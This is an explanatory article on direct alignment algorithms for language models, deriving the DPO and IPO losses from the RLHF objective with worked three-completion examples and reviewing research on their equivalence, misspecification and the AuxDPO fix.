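# Direct alignment algorithms: how DPO, IPO and ORPO learn from preferences, and why they carry over between domains

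## Preference pairs and the probability of a completion

Direct alignment algorithms train generative models, mostly language models, on comparisons between outputs. Each training example contains a prompt and two outputs, one marked as better, and the algorithm raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one. Unlike reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older method that uses the same comparisons, these algorithms don't need a second model to score outputs or a reinforcement learning loop to raise those scores. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023. Identity preference optimization (IPO) followed in the same year and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) in 2024.

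All three work on one quantity, the probability that a model gives to a whole output.

### The probability of a whole answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, it produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One token is then drawn from that distribution, and the process repeats until the answer ends. Researchers call the finished output a completion, and the probability of a completion y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

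π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The symbol π stands for the policy, a reinforcement learning term for the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over completions to each prompt. A completion can be text, an image, a protein sequence or any other output to which the model can assign an exact or approximate probability.

A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36. Longer answers shrink fast. Suppose a model is fairly sure of itself and gives every token in a 200-token answer a probability of 0.8. The whole answer then has a probability of about 4 in 10²⁰, and that may well be a good answer which the model would be happy to produce in many near-identical wordings. Numbers this small are awkward to compute with, so practitioners take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

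log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

The log-probabilities of the tokens in the 200-token answer sum to about −44.6 (using natural logarithms). Every extra token adds a negative term, so a long answer nearly always has a lower log-probability than a short one, regardless of quality. Some methods, including ORPO, divide the sum by the number of tokens for this or a related reason. DPO and IPO instead compare each completion's log-probability with its value before training.

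### Preference pairs and where the labels come from

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two completions, one labelled preferred and the other dispreferred. For the prompt "What is 17 × 6?", the preferred completion might be "17 × 6 = 102" and the dispreferred one "17 × 6 = 112". Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write each pair as a triplet (x, y_w, y_l), with w for the winner and l for the loser. Many papers call the two completions "chosen" and "rejected" instead.

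The triplet does not record how much better the winner is. People who collect such data often ask raters for this, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes five-point and eight-point scales that run from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Training then usually reduces the grade to a win or loss. The label also hides disagreement between raters. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023), which introduced IPO, treats the true preference as the probability that a randomly picked rater would choose one completion over the other. If eight raters in ten would pick the first answer, a dataset with one label per pair still records only a single win for that answer, or a single loss if the label came from one of the other two raters.

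Labels originally came from human raters, who are expensive. Lambert puts one of the smaller contracts with a data vendor at about $500,000. AI judges now label much of the open data. In UltraFeedback, the first prominent dataset labeled this way, a strong model rates several answers to each prompt. The highest-rated answer becomes the preferred completion, and a randomly chosen lower-rated one becomes the dispreferred completion. AI judges have biases, including one toward long answers, and these biases carry over into the training data.

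In some domains an automatic check can replace the judge. For a mathematics problem, a correct solution is preferred to an incorrect one. For an instruction with a checkable constraint, such as a rule about the first letter of each sentence, a developer can generate one answer with the constraint in the prompt and another without it, then pair both with the full prompt and label the first as preferred. The training loss takes the same kind of triplet (prompt, preferred completion, rejected completion) however the label was produced.

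### A prompt with three completions

An example small enough to work by hand shows much of what the losses do. The model can give only three completions to a prompt, the single tokens A, B and C. The data contain one pair for this prompt, with A preferred to B, and C never appears in the data. Before preference training, the model gives A a probability of 0.2, B 0.3 and C 0.5.

So the model starts with A and B in the wrong order, and it gives half of its probability to C, which no one has judged. C might be better than A or worse than B. In a real language model, C stands for the vast number of completions that no dataset will ever contain, which together usually hold nearly all of the probability.

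### Why imitation is not enough

The simplest way to use the pair would be to discard B and train the model to imitate A. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of a good completion y given a prompt x by minimising −log π(y | x). Developers use SFT to turn a raw model, which only continues text, into one that answers questions.

Imitating A gives the model no information about B. Probabilities must sum to one, so raising A's probability lowers others, but the loss function does not single out the bad answer. A model computes its token probabilities from raw scores, one per token. If the scores can move independently, a small SFT step on A raises A's score and lowers each other score in proportion to that token's current probability. In the example, the downward push is 0.3 on B, the rejected answer, and 0.5 on C, which no one has rejected.

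In a real network the scores are not independent, so training on preferred replies can also raise the probability of dispreferred ones. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred replies from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of rated dialogues. The probability of the dispreferred replies rose together with that of the preferred ones, and some dispreferred replies ended up more probable than their preferred counterparts. This was a pilot on one small model, but the effect has a simple explanation. A bad reply shares the topic, the format and most of the vocabulary of a good reply to the same prompt, so most of what the network learns from the good reply also makes the bad one more likely. To counter this, the loss must also penalize the dispreferred reply.

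### RLHF: a reward model, then reinforcement learning

RLHF supplies that push indirectly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the standard procedure in three stages, starting with SFT on good completions.

In the second stage the SFT model produces pairs of answers, raters pick the better of each pair, and developers train a separate network, the reward model, to give every completion a score r(x, y) that agrees with the raters' choices. Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which each completion has a score and the chance of winning a comparison depends only on the difference between scores:

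P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Equal scores give each side an even chance. A lead of 1 gives the leader a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as scores of 1 and 0, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a score. The reward model's training loss is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over the pairs. A pair adds little to the loss when the winner's score is well above the loser's.

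The assumption rules out cycles, in which raters mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of scores can reproduce them.

The third stage trains the policy to produce completions that score well. Left to itself, this training would go wrong, because the reward model has learned only from completions of the kind the SFT model writes, and its scores are unreliable elsewhere. The policy could also collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model that is usually taken straight after SFT:

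maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average runs over prompts and over completions that the policy itself generates. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average, over completions y drawn from π, of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

It is zero when the two models agree on every completion and positive otherwise. The parameter β sets the price of each unit of divergence. With a large β the policy stays close to the reference model; with a small one it can go further in pursuit of reward. (Azar and colleagues write τ for the same parameter.)

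Ordinary gradient training can't optimize this objective directly, because sampling a completion means picking discrete tokens, and a discrete pick has no derivative. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning, most often an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, PPO makes the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats. This works and was used to train the first ChatGPT, but it requires running several large networks at once, generating new text throughout training, and tuning many settings.

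### The log-ratio and the margin

The ratio inside the KL formula is useful by itself. For any completion, the log-ratio is

log-ratio(y) = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

The log-ratio measures how much training has changed the completion's probability. It is positive if the completion has become more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if it has become less likely. If training raises the 200-token answer's log-probability from −44.6 to −42.6, the log-ratio is 2, so the answer is about seven times as probable as before, though still very improbable. The log-ratio removes the starting level that made long and short completions hard to compare, but length can still affect it because a long completion has more tokens whose probabilities can change.

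The margin of a preference pair is the log-ratio of the preferred completion minus that of the dispreferred one:

margin = log-ratio(y_w) − log-ratio(y_l)

Computing the margin for a pair takes four numbers, the log-probabilities of both completions under the policy and the reference model. The reference model never changes, so its two log-probabilities can be computed once and stored. The margin is zero at the start of training, when the two models are the same, and it grows as the preferred completion becomes more likely under the policy relative to the dispreferred one.

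The table shows the running example at the start and under two policies that training might conceivably reach.

| | A (preferred) | B (dispreferred) | C (not in the data) | Margin | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| First policy | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Second policy | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Under the first policy, A's log-ratio is log(0.3/0.2) = 0.405 and B's is log(0.2/0.3) = −0.405, so the margin is 0.81. This is the change one would hope for, since A and B have swapped probabilities and C's is unchanged. The second policy has the same margin, although A has lost most of its probability and C now has nearly all of the total. The margin depends only on the odds of A against B, which change from 2:3 to 3:2 under both policies. The KL divergence, which covers all three completions, is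 about twelve times larger for the second policy.

### What makes an algorithm direct

A completion in a preference dataset is already written. No one has to sample it, and its probability under the policy is an ordinary differentiable function of the network's parameters. A loss made out of such probabilities can therefore train the policy by plain gradient descent, much as SFT does. That is the sense of "direct": preference data go straight into the policy's loss, with no separate reward model in between and no reinforcement learning loop. (It also means that any source at all may have written the completions, including a quite different model.)

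The name "direct alignment algorithms" comes from Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They put several methods into one formula, in which the loss is a convex function of β times the margin, and DPO and IPO differ only in the choice of function. *BPO* (2024) calls the same group "direct alignment from preferences", and Lambert uses "direct alignment algorithms" but concedes in *Lecture 6* that the name "didn't stick much". ORPO doesn't fit the formula, because it has no reference model and so no log-ratios, but it belongs to the family in the broader sense, since it also trains a policy directly from pairs.

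According to Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a method called SLiC-HF came out slightly before DPO but did not catch on, for reasons of both luck and effectiveness. A Stanford group introduced DPO in May 2023, showing that a reward could be computed from the policy's own log-ratios, without a separate reward model. DPO was also slow to catch on. Users took some months to find that it works best with surprisingly low learning rates, and the first well-known model trained with it, Zephyr-β, came out in October.

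IPO came out that same month, from Google DeepMind. Azar and colleagues agreed with dropping the reward model but objected that DPO still relied on the Bradley–Terry assumption, which in their analysis leaves it prone to overfitting when the preferences in the data are nearly unanimous. ORPO followed in March 2024 from KAIST, in South Korea. Hong and colleagues' method combines SFT and preference learning in a single stage and drops the reference model.

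Dozens of other variants exist, and DPO itself is still used. Lambert lists the open models SmolLM 3 (July 2025) and Olmo 3 (November 2025) among those trained with it. He thinks DPO will produce a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories with the engineering staff for reinforcement learning now get higher peak performance by other means.

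## Direct preference optimization (DPO): a reward read from changes in probability

For each preference pair, DPO minimises −log σ(β · margin), which shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from the RLHF objective. Their derivation explains the roles of β and the reference model in the formula and shows the conditions under which DPO and RLHF have the same solution.

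### The best policy for a given reward

Suppose the reward r(x, y) of every completion is already available. For one prompt, RLHF then looks for the policy π with the highest value of

average, over y drawn from π, of r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation, and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

minimise: average of log [π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))]

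This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator. The trouble is that the denominator doesn't sum to one over the completions, so it isn't a probability distribution. Its sum has a name, the partition function:

Z(x) = sum over all y of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing by Z(x) produces a proper distribution,

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

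and the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reference model and the reward, but not on π. Only the KL term can change, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. So π* is the best policy. (The formula is older than DPO. Rafailov and colleagues took it from earlier reinforcement learning papers, one of them from 2007.)

The optimum is the reference model with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the total scaled back to one. In the running example, take β = 0.1 and suppose that A has a reward of 0.1 while B and C have zero:

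| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Reference × exp(r/β) | 0.544 | 0.300 | 0.500 | Z = 1.344 |
| Best policy π* | 0.405 | 0.223 | 0.372 | 1 |

A's probability doubles, and B and C shrink in proportion.

This calculation takes a minute by hand with three completions. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible answers of 200 tokens, far too many to sum over in Z(x). RLHF therefore uses reinforcement learning to approximate π*.

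### Solving for the reward

DPO uses the same formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

For A in the table, the log-ratio is 0.705 and log Z is 0.295. Their sum is 1, and multiplying it by 0.1 gives 0.1, the reward at the start.

The intractable Z(x) is still there, but it is the same for every completion to a prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model only the difference between two rewards matters, and in the difference Z(x) cancels:

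r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β · log-ratio(y_w) − β · log-ratio(y_l) = β · margin

so that

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(β · margin), with the margin measured under π*

This equation connects the raters' choices to the best policy without mentioning a reward. Nobody has π* yet, but the equation gives a way to look for it. Put the trainable policy in its place and choose the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The result is the DPO loss:

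L = −average over pairs of log σ(β · log-ratio(y_w) − β · log-ratio(y_l))

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss from RLHF, with β · log-ratio in place of the model's score. Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version for rankings of more than two answers, though Lambert notes that practitioners use it far less.

Since every margin starts at zero, every pair in every dataset starts with a loss of −log 0.5 = 0.693.

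### The implicit reward

Rafailov and colleagues call β · log-ratio(y) the implicit reward of a completion. Anyone who has both models can compute it for any completion, including ones outside the training data, and use it to rank answers as an ordinary reward model would, although no part of the network outputs it. Lambert thinks people often miss that DPO fits a reward model whose best policy is the network itself, even though it appears to train a policy without a reward.

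Restricting rewards to the form β · log-ratio loses nothing in principle. Two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same choices and have the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each family of such equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of this form, the one for which Z(x) = 1. The proof assumes that the reference model gives every completion some probability and that the policy can represent any distribution, which no real network can do.

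Leaving out the constant β log Z(x) doesn't change the best policy, but according to Rafailov and colleagues it can make PPO's updates noisy. PPO implementations compensate by learning an estimate of the constant or by subtracting the score of a human-written answer, and DPO needs neither step.

The two policies from the earlier table, which share a margin of 0.81, also share a loss of 0.653 at β = 0.1. Their implicit rewards differ:

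| Implicit reward at β = 0.1 | A | B | C | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy (0.30, 0.20, 0.50) | 0.041 | −0.041 | 0 | 0.081 |
| Second policy (0.03, 0.02, 0.95) | −0.190 | −0.271 | 0.064 | 0.081 |

Under the second policy C, which no one has judged, has the highest implicit reward of the three.

The loss of 0.653 is barely below the starting value, even though A and B have swapped probabilities, because β is small. If 73% of raters prefer A, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is 1, and with β = 0.1 the matching margin is 10. The odds of A against B then have to rise by a factor of about 22,000. That is an enormous change for single tokens, but for two 200-token answers it can come from an average log-probability shift of 0.025 per token, up in A and down in B. This is part of why values like 0.1 are workable for long text.

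### The gradient

Training follows the gradient of the loss, which for one pair is

gradient of L = −β · σ(−β · margin) · [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)]

Gradient descent moves the parameters against the gradient, so the minus sign disappears from the update. The term ∇ log π(y_w | x) is the direction that makes the preferred completion more probable, the same direction SFT follows. Subtracting ∇ log π(y_l | x) makes the dispreferred completion less probable.

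The factor in front, β · σ(−β · margin), sets the size of the step. σ(−β · margin) is the probability that the dispreferred completion would win according to the current implicit rewards, so pairs that those rewards rank in the wrong order get the most weight. With β = 0.1, the weight is 0.05 at the start, when the margin is 0, and falls to 0.027 at a margin of 10 and 0.005 at a margin of 30. A badly misordered pair, with a margin of −30, has a weight of 0.095, close to the ceiling of 0.1.

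"Wrongly" here is relative to the reference model. In the running example, B starts ahead of A, but the pair gets a weight of 0.05, the same as if A had started ahead.

If the raw scores of A, B and C can move independently, the first update raises A's score by 0.05 times the learning rate and lowers B's by the same amount. Unlike SFT on A, it doesn't change C's score. Once the DPO updates total 0.405 in each direction, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, which is the first policy in the table. In real networks, the scores share parameters, and even the preferred completion can lose probability, as the section "Why the preferred completion can become less probable" explains.

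The reference model appears in this gradient only through the weight, because its own probabilities are constants and have no gradient. Without the weight, the method no longer uses the reference model, and it raises log π(y_w | x) and lowers log π(y_l | x) at full strength throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues tried this under the name "unlikelihood". On Reddit summarisation prompts, the trained model wrote a word or a short phrase and then repeated "when" dozens of times. They attributed this to the unconstrained pressure to make bad answers less likely. This is plausible because a log-probability has no lower bound, so the objective can keep improving by lowering the probability of an answer that the model would already never produce. They dropped the method from their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its output was mostly meaningless.

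### The original experiments

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. By default, they used β = 0.1, batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

The cleanest test was sentiment control, in which GPT-2-large, already fine-tuned on film reviews, had to continue the opening words of a review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure how well each method solved the RLHF problem. The model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and the classifier's scores turned each set of four into six preference pairs. Over 22 training runs with different settings, the researchers recorded average reward and KL divergence from the reference model every 100 steps. DPO got more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, and it also beat a version of PPO with direct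 access to the classifier. Both methods have the same objective, so the difference must come from how well each one optimises it, at least in those implementations.

The summarisation experiment used Reddit posts, human preference data and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared the outputs with human-written summaries. With the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%. PPO was much more sensitive to temperature, and at high temperatures it could fall to the level of the untuned model. Further SFT on the preferred summaries brought no significant improvement. In a direct comparison, human raters chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had seen in training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

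Using GPT-4 as a judge was newer then, and the paper checks its judgments against those of human raters. In the comparison of DPO with PPO, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 67% of the time when the prompt asked for concise summaries, while two human raters agreed with each other 65% of the time. With a simpler prompt, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

For single-turn dialogue, the researchers used the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia and HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 170,000 conversations. They had no suitable SFT model, so they made a reference model by fine-tuning Pythia on the preferred replies. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies beat the preferred replies in the test set, according to GPT-4. It did about as well as sampling 128 replies and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, which takes far too much computation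 for ordinary use. This task provides weaker evidence against PPO than the other two, because the only PPO model the researchers could find for these data did no better than the base model, and they used best-of-128 as a substitute.

These results were good evidence that DPO could match PPO on small models with little tuning. In later comparisons, reinforcement learning mostly did better than DPO (see "Who produced the completions").

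### When DPO and RLHF have the same solution

The abstract of the DPO paper promises to solve the standard RLHF problem with a simple classification loss. The algebra above supports that, given four premises:

- Raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The policy network can represent the best policy π*.
- The preference pairs cover the completions that matter.
- Training reaches the minimum of the loss.

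The next section, on IPO, covers the doubts about Bradley–Terry. Coverage is a problem because RLHF measures its KL penalty on completions sampled from the current policy, while the DPO loss uses only completions in the dataset. "Who produced the completions" discusses this.

DPO's derivation assumes that training reaches the optimum of the loss, which nobody would want with typical data. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, consider a dataset in which each prompt has one pair and one label, so the recorded preference is 100% for the winner. The loss can then always fall further as the margin grows, and the policies that minimise it don't depend on the reference model, whatever the value of β. Trained DPO models do still resemble their reference models, which Hu and colleagues attribute to implicit constraints in training. They add that common practices such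 as early stopping and weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters toward zero) make the connection to RLHF less clear, since the derivation assumes an unconstrained optimum. In practice, then, the number of training steps and the learning rate partly control how far the policy moves from the reference model, which in theory is the role of β.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that equivalence also requires the best RLHF policy to give each preferred completion more probability than its dispreferred partner. This condition can fail when the reference model strongly favours the dispreferred one. In the running example, where the reference odds of A against B are 2 to 3, A needs a reward lead of more than 0.04 to become more probable than B at β = 0.1. With a lead of 0.02, the best policy would still favour B.

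This is true of the best policy, but DPO and RLHF still appear to be equivalent. The derivation uses only differences in reward, which are correct whichever completion is more probable. Yang and colleagues concede that RLHF also produces a policy that prefers the worse answer in such cases, because that is the optimal trade-off between reward and KL. Their objection is better read as a criticism of the goal that both methods share. Its practical lesson is that a falling DPO loss doesn't guarantee that the model now prefers the better answer. To address this, they require an extra lead for the preferred completion. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chat answers, from 28.9% for DPO to 32.6%.

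### When the policy can't express the reward

The remaining premise, about the policy network, is strictly speaking always false. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines how this affects DPO. A language model has billions of parameters, but there are vastly more possible prompts and completions, so the model can't set every probability independently. The implicit rewards it can express form a lower-dimensional surface in the space of all reward functions, and the true reward will usually lie off that surface.

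Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO then selects the point on the surface closest to the true reward, where closeness is how well the implicit reward predicts the outcome of each comparison, weighted by how often that comparison occurs in the data. If the true reward is on the surface, DPO finds it whatever the weights. If it is off the surface, DPO is what statisticians call misspecified. Some of its predictions must then be wrong, and the errors will tend to fall on comparisons that are rare in the data.

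They give an example small enough to check by hand. Completions 1, 2 and 3 have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the completions probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so raising θ makes completion 1 more likely and completion 2 less likely. The implicit rewards of completions 1 and 2, relative to completion 3, are βθ and −βθ. To match the true rewards, βθ would have to equal both 1 and −2, which is impossible.

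The comparisons therefore pull in different directions. Completion 1 usually beats completion 3, which pulls θ up. Completion 2 usually beats both of the others, which pulls θ down. Where θ settles depends on how many comparisons of each kind there are:

| | θ | Completion 1 (reward 1) | Completion 2 (reward 2) | Completion 3 (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
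| DPO, 50 comparisons of 1 with 3 and 5 of each other pair | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| DPO, 10 comparisons of each pair | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |

DPO does well with balanced data, but with the lopsided data it makes the best completion the least likely one, and the average reward ends up lower than before training. This can happen even if every label matches the true reward.

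The problem is that DPO fits predictions about comparisons, and when the policy is restricted, a good fit on the common comparisons can produce a bad policy. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have raised the average reward on the same one-parameter policy, because it maximises reward (less the KL penalty) over the available policies. More data wouldn't help DPO here, because the result already assumes an unlimited supply of comparisons in those proportions. A better optimiser wouldn't help either, since θ = 0.40 is the true minimum of the loss. Poor coverage isn't the cause, because every completion starts with a probability of one third and appears in the comparisons.

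### AuxDPO

AuxDPO, the fix that Gopalan and colleagues propose, relies on the fact that many different reward functions lead to the same best policy in RLHF when the policy is restricted. This happens because some changes to the reward favour no direction in which the policy can move. In the example, adding the same amount to the rewards of completions 1 and 2 is such a change. The policy can only make one more likely by making the other less likely, so no move from its starting point would benefit from the added reward.

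AuxDPO gives every completion in the dataset an extra trainable number, two per pair, and adds it to the implicit reward inside the DPO loss. A penalty keeps these numbers close to the changes that wouldn't affect the RLHF solution. They can then represent the part of the true reward that the policy can't express. In the example with β = 1, setting θ = −0.5 gives implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0, and extra numbers of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 bring the totals to the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. These totals fit every comparison, so the proportions in the data no longer matter. AuxDPO reaches θ = −0.50 with either dataset, which gives completion 2 a probability of 0.51 and raises the average reward to 1.20.

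The researchers also compared the methods on three language models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B. They used two benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, and RewardBench v2, which contains pairs of better and worse answers. In one setting they trained the models on part of the benchmark, and in the other on UltraFeedback. AuxDPO improved accuracy more than DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and setting. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote its own answers to MMLU-Pro, it got 25.4% right before training. After training on UltraFeedback, it got 27.1% right with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. The gap was smaller after training on MMLU-Pro questions, with 46.6% right for DPO and 52.0% for AuxDPO.

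This is a large improvement for a change to the loss, but in the 8B runs AuxDPO used about 82 GiB of memory on most of the GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from fixing misspecification. AuxDPO's advantage was especially clear when the researchers trained only the last layer or a small add-on to it, which supports that explanation because a restricted policy should hurt most there. But the theory is accurate only near the reference model, where β is large, and the extra number for each completion could help in other ways, such as by absorbing noise in the labels. The comparison also lacks an RLHF model, so it doesn't show that AuxDPO reaches the RLHF solution outside the three-completion toy example. That example proves that DPO can go badly wrong even with clean data, but it doesn't show how often an 8-billion-parameter model has the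 same problem when all its weights are trained.

### The reward model can be the weaker part

RLHF also has a network that can be limited in what it expresses, the reward model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO under different limits on the reward model and the policy, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If the reward model can express the true reward and the policy can express π*, both methods reach the best policy. If the reward model can express the true reward but the policy can't express π*, RLHF still finds the best policy available and DPO may not, which agrees with Gopalan and colleagues. Collecting new comparisons from the current policy during training doesn't always close this gap.

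If the reward model is too limited but the policy is not, DPO does better because it fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without first training a weaker reward model on them. This situation is plausible, since one well-known RLHF system paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. If both are too limited, neither method is always better, though RLHF and DPO again perform equally well when the two networks can express exactly the same rewards.

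The case where RLHF has the advantage may matter even with large policies, because judging an answer is often easier than writing one, so a true reward can be simple while the best policy for it is complicated. Shi and colleagues show that a simple reward can also favour RLHF when both networks are adequate but data are limited. They construct a task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, DPO's error shrinks no faster than d/n, while a reward model trained to favour simple explanations can reach roughly k log d / n. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, the difference is about a hundredfold, ignoring constants. RLHF can use the reward's simplicity because it estimates the reward separately, whereas DPO estimates it through the policy's log-ratios, where that simplicity may not be visible.

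## Identity preference optimization (IPO): a fixed target for the gap between completions

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin of a pair grows, however large the margin already is. IPO gives the margin a target instead:

L = average over pairs of (margin − 1/(2β))²

The loss is zero when the margin equals 1/(2β) and rises on either side. The target is 5 at β = 0.1 and 1 at β = 0.5, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as in DPO. IPO uses the same four log-probabilities per pair as DPO, and their code differs by a line or two.

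In *IPO*, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) use the same abbreviation for "implicit preference optimization", in which a model rates its own answers. The model is asked whether an answer is suitable, and the probability it assigns to the word "Yes" is the rating. The best-rated and worst-rated answers form a preference pair, which is then used for ordinary DPO training. This method produces preference labels and is unrelated to the squared loss.

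### An objective without the Bradley–Terry model

RLHF and DPO both turn win rates into scores with the help of the Bradley–Terry model. Azar and colleagues start from an objective that leaves the conversion open:

maximise: average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy and y′ from a fixed source of completions, μ, such as the model that generated the dataset. P(y beats y′) is the share of raters who would choose y. Ψ (psi) can be any function that never decreases, so winning more often never counts against a completion. This objective is called Ψ-preference optimisation, or ΨPO.

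Its best policy has the same form as in the DPO derivation, with an average over opponents in place of the reward:

π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(g(y)/β), where g(y) = average over y′ from μ of Ψ(P(y beats y′))

Suppose Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log[q/(1 − q)]. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds that y beats y′ are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, which doesn't affect the best policy. So with this Ψ, ΨPO has the same solution as RLHF and DPO.

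Log-odds stretch the probability scale near 0% and 100%. Raising a win rate from 50% to 75% adds about 1.1 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.7%, although hardly any rater would notice the second improvement. At 100%, the log-odds are infinite.

IPO is named after the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, which it uses for Ψ. With this choice, g(y) is the average win rate of y against completions from μ, so it can't exceed 1. The two improvements above are then worth 0.25 and less than 0.007.

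### A single label in place of a win rate

Maximising this objective directly would require reinforcement learning, with the average win rate as the reward. Azar and colleagues avoid that in the way DPO does, by comparing two completions under the best policy so that the normalising constant cancels:

margin of y over y′ = [g(y) − g(y′)] / β

A policy could learn by regression, adjusting its margins until they match the right-hand side. But a preference dataset doesn't contain average win rates; it usually has one label per pair.

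Azar and colleagues prove that regression on the recorded labels leads to the same policy as regression on the true win rates, provided y and y′ are independent draws from μ. The regression on labels minimises the average of (margin − I/β)², where I is 1 if y won the recorded comparison and 0 if it lost. The label for any one pair can be far from the quantity it replaces, but the errors cancel in the average because each completion is equally likely to come first or second and the margin is a difference between one term for y and one term for y′.

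Every recorded pair then counts twice, once in each order. With the winner first, the label is 1 and the target is 1/β. With the loser first, the label is 0 and the target is 0. The average of the two squared errors is

½ · [(margin − 1/β)² + margin²] = (margin − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²)

The last term is a constant, and dropping it leaves the IPO loss. The target 1/(2β) is simply halfway between 1/β and 0.

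Gradient descent on this loss pushes the probabilities of the two completions in the same directions as DPO, but with a different weight. DPO's weight is positive at every margin, whereas IPO's is proportional to the remaining distance, 1/(2β) − margin, so it reaches zero at the target and becomes negative beyond it. If a pair overshoots, perhaps because of updates on other pairs, IPO lowers the probability of the preferred completion relative to that of the dispreferred one.

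In the running example, where A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, IPO with β = 0.5 stops at 0.326, 0.180 and 0.494 if the raw scores can move independently. DPO has no stopping point, so given enough steps, A's probability approaches 1 and those of B and C approach 0.

### When one completion always wins

Azar and colleagues mainly object to how DPO handles unanimous preferences. If every rater prefers one completion, the Bradley–Terry model can only reproduce this with an infinite gap in reward. The best policy then gives the losing completion zero probability, however large β is, so β no longer keeps the policy close to the reference model.

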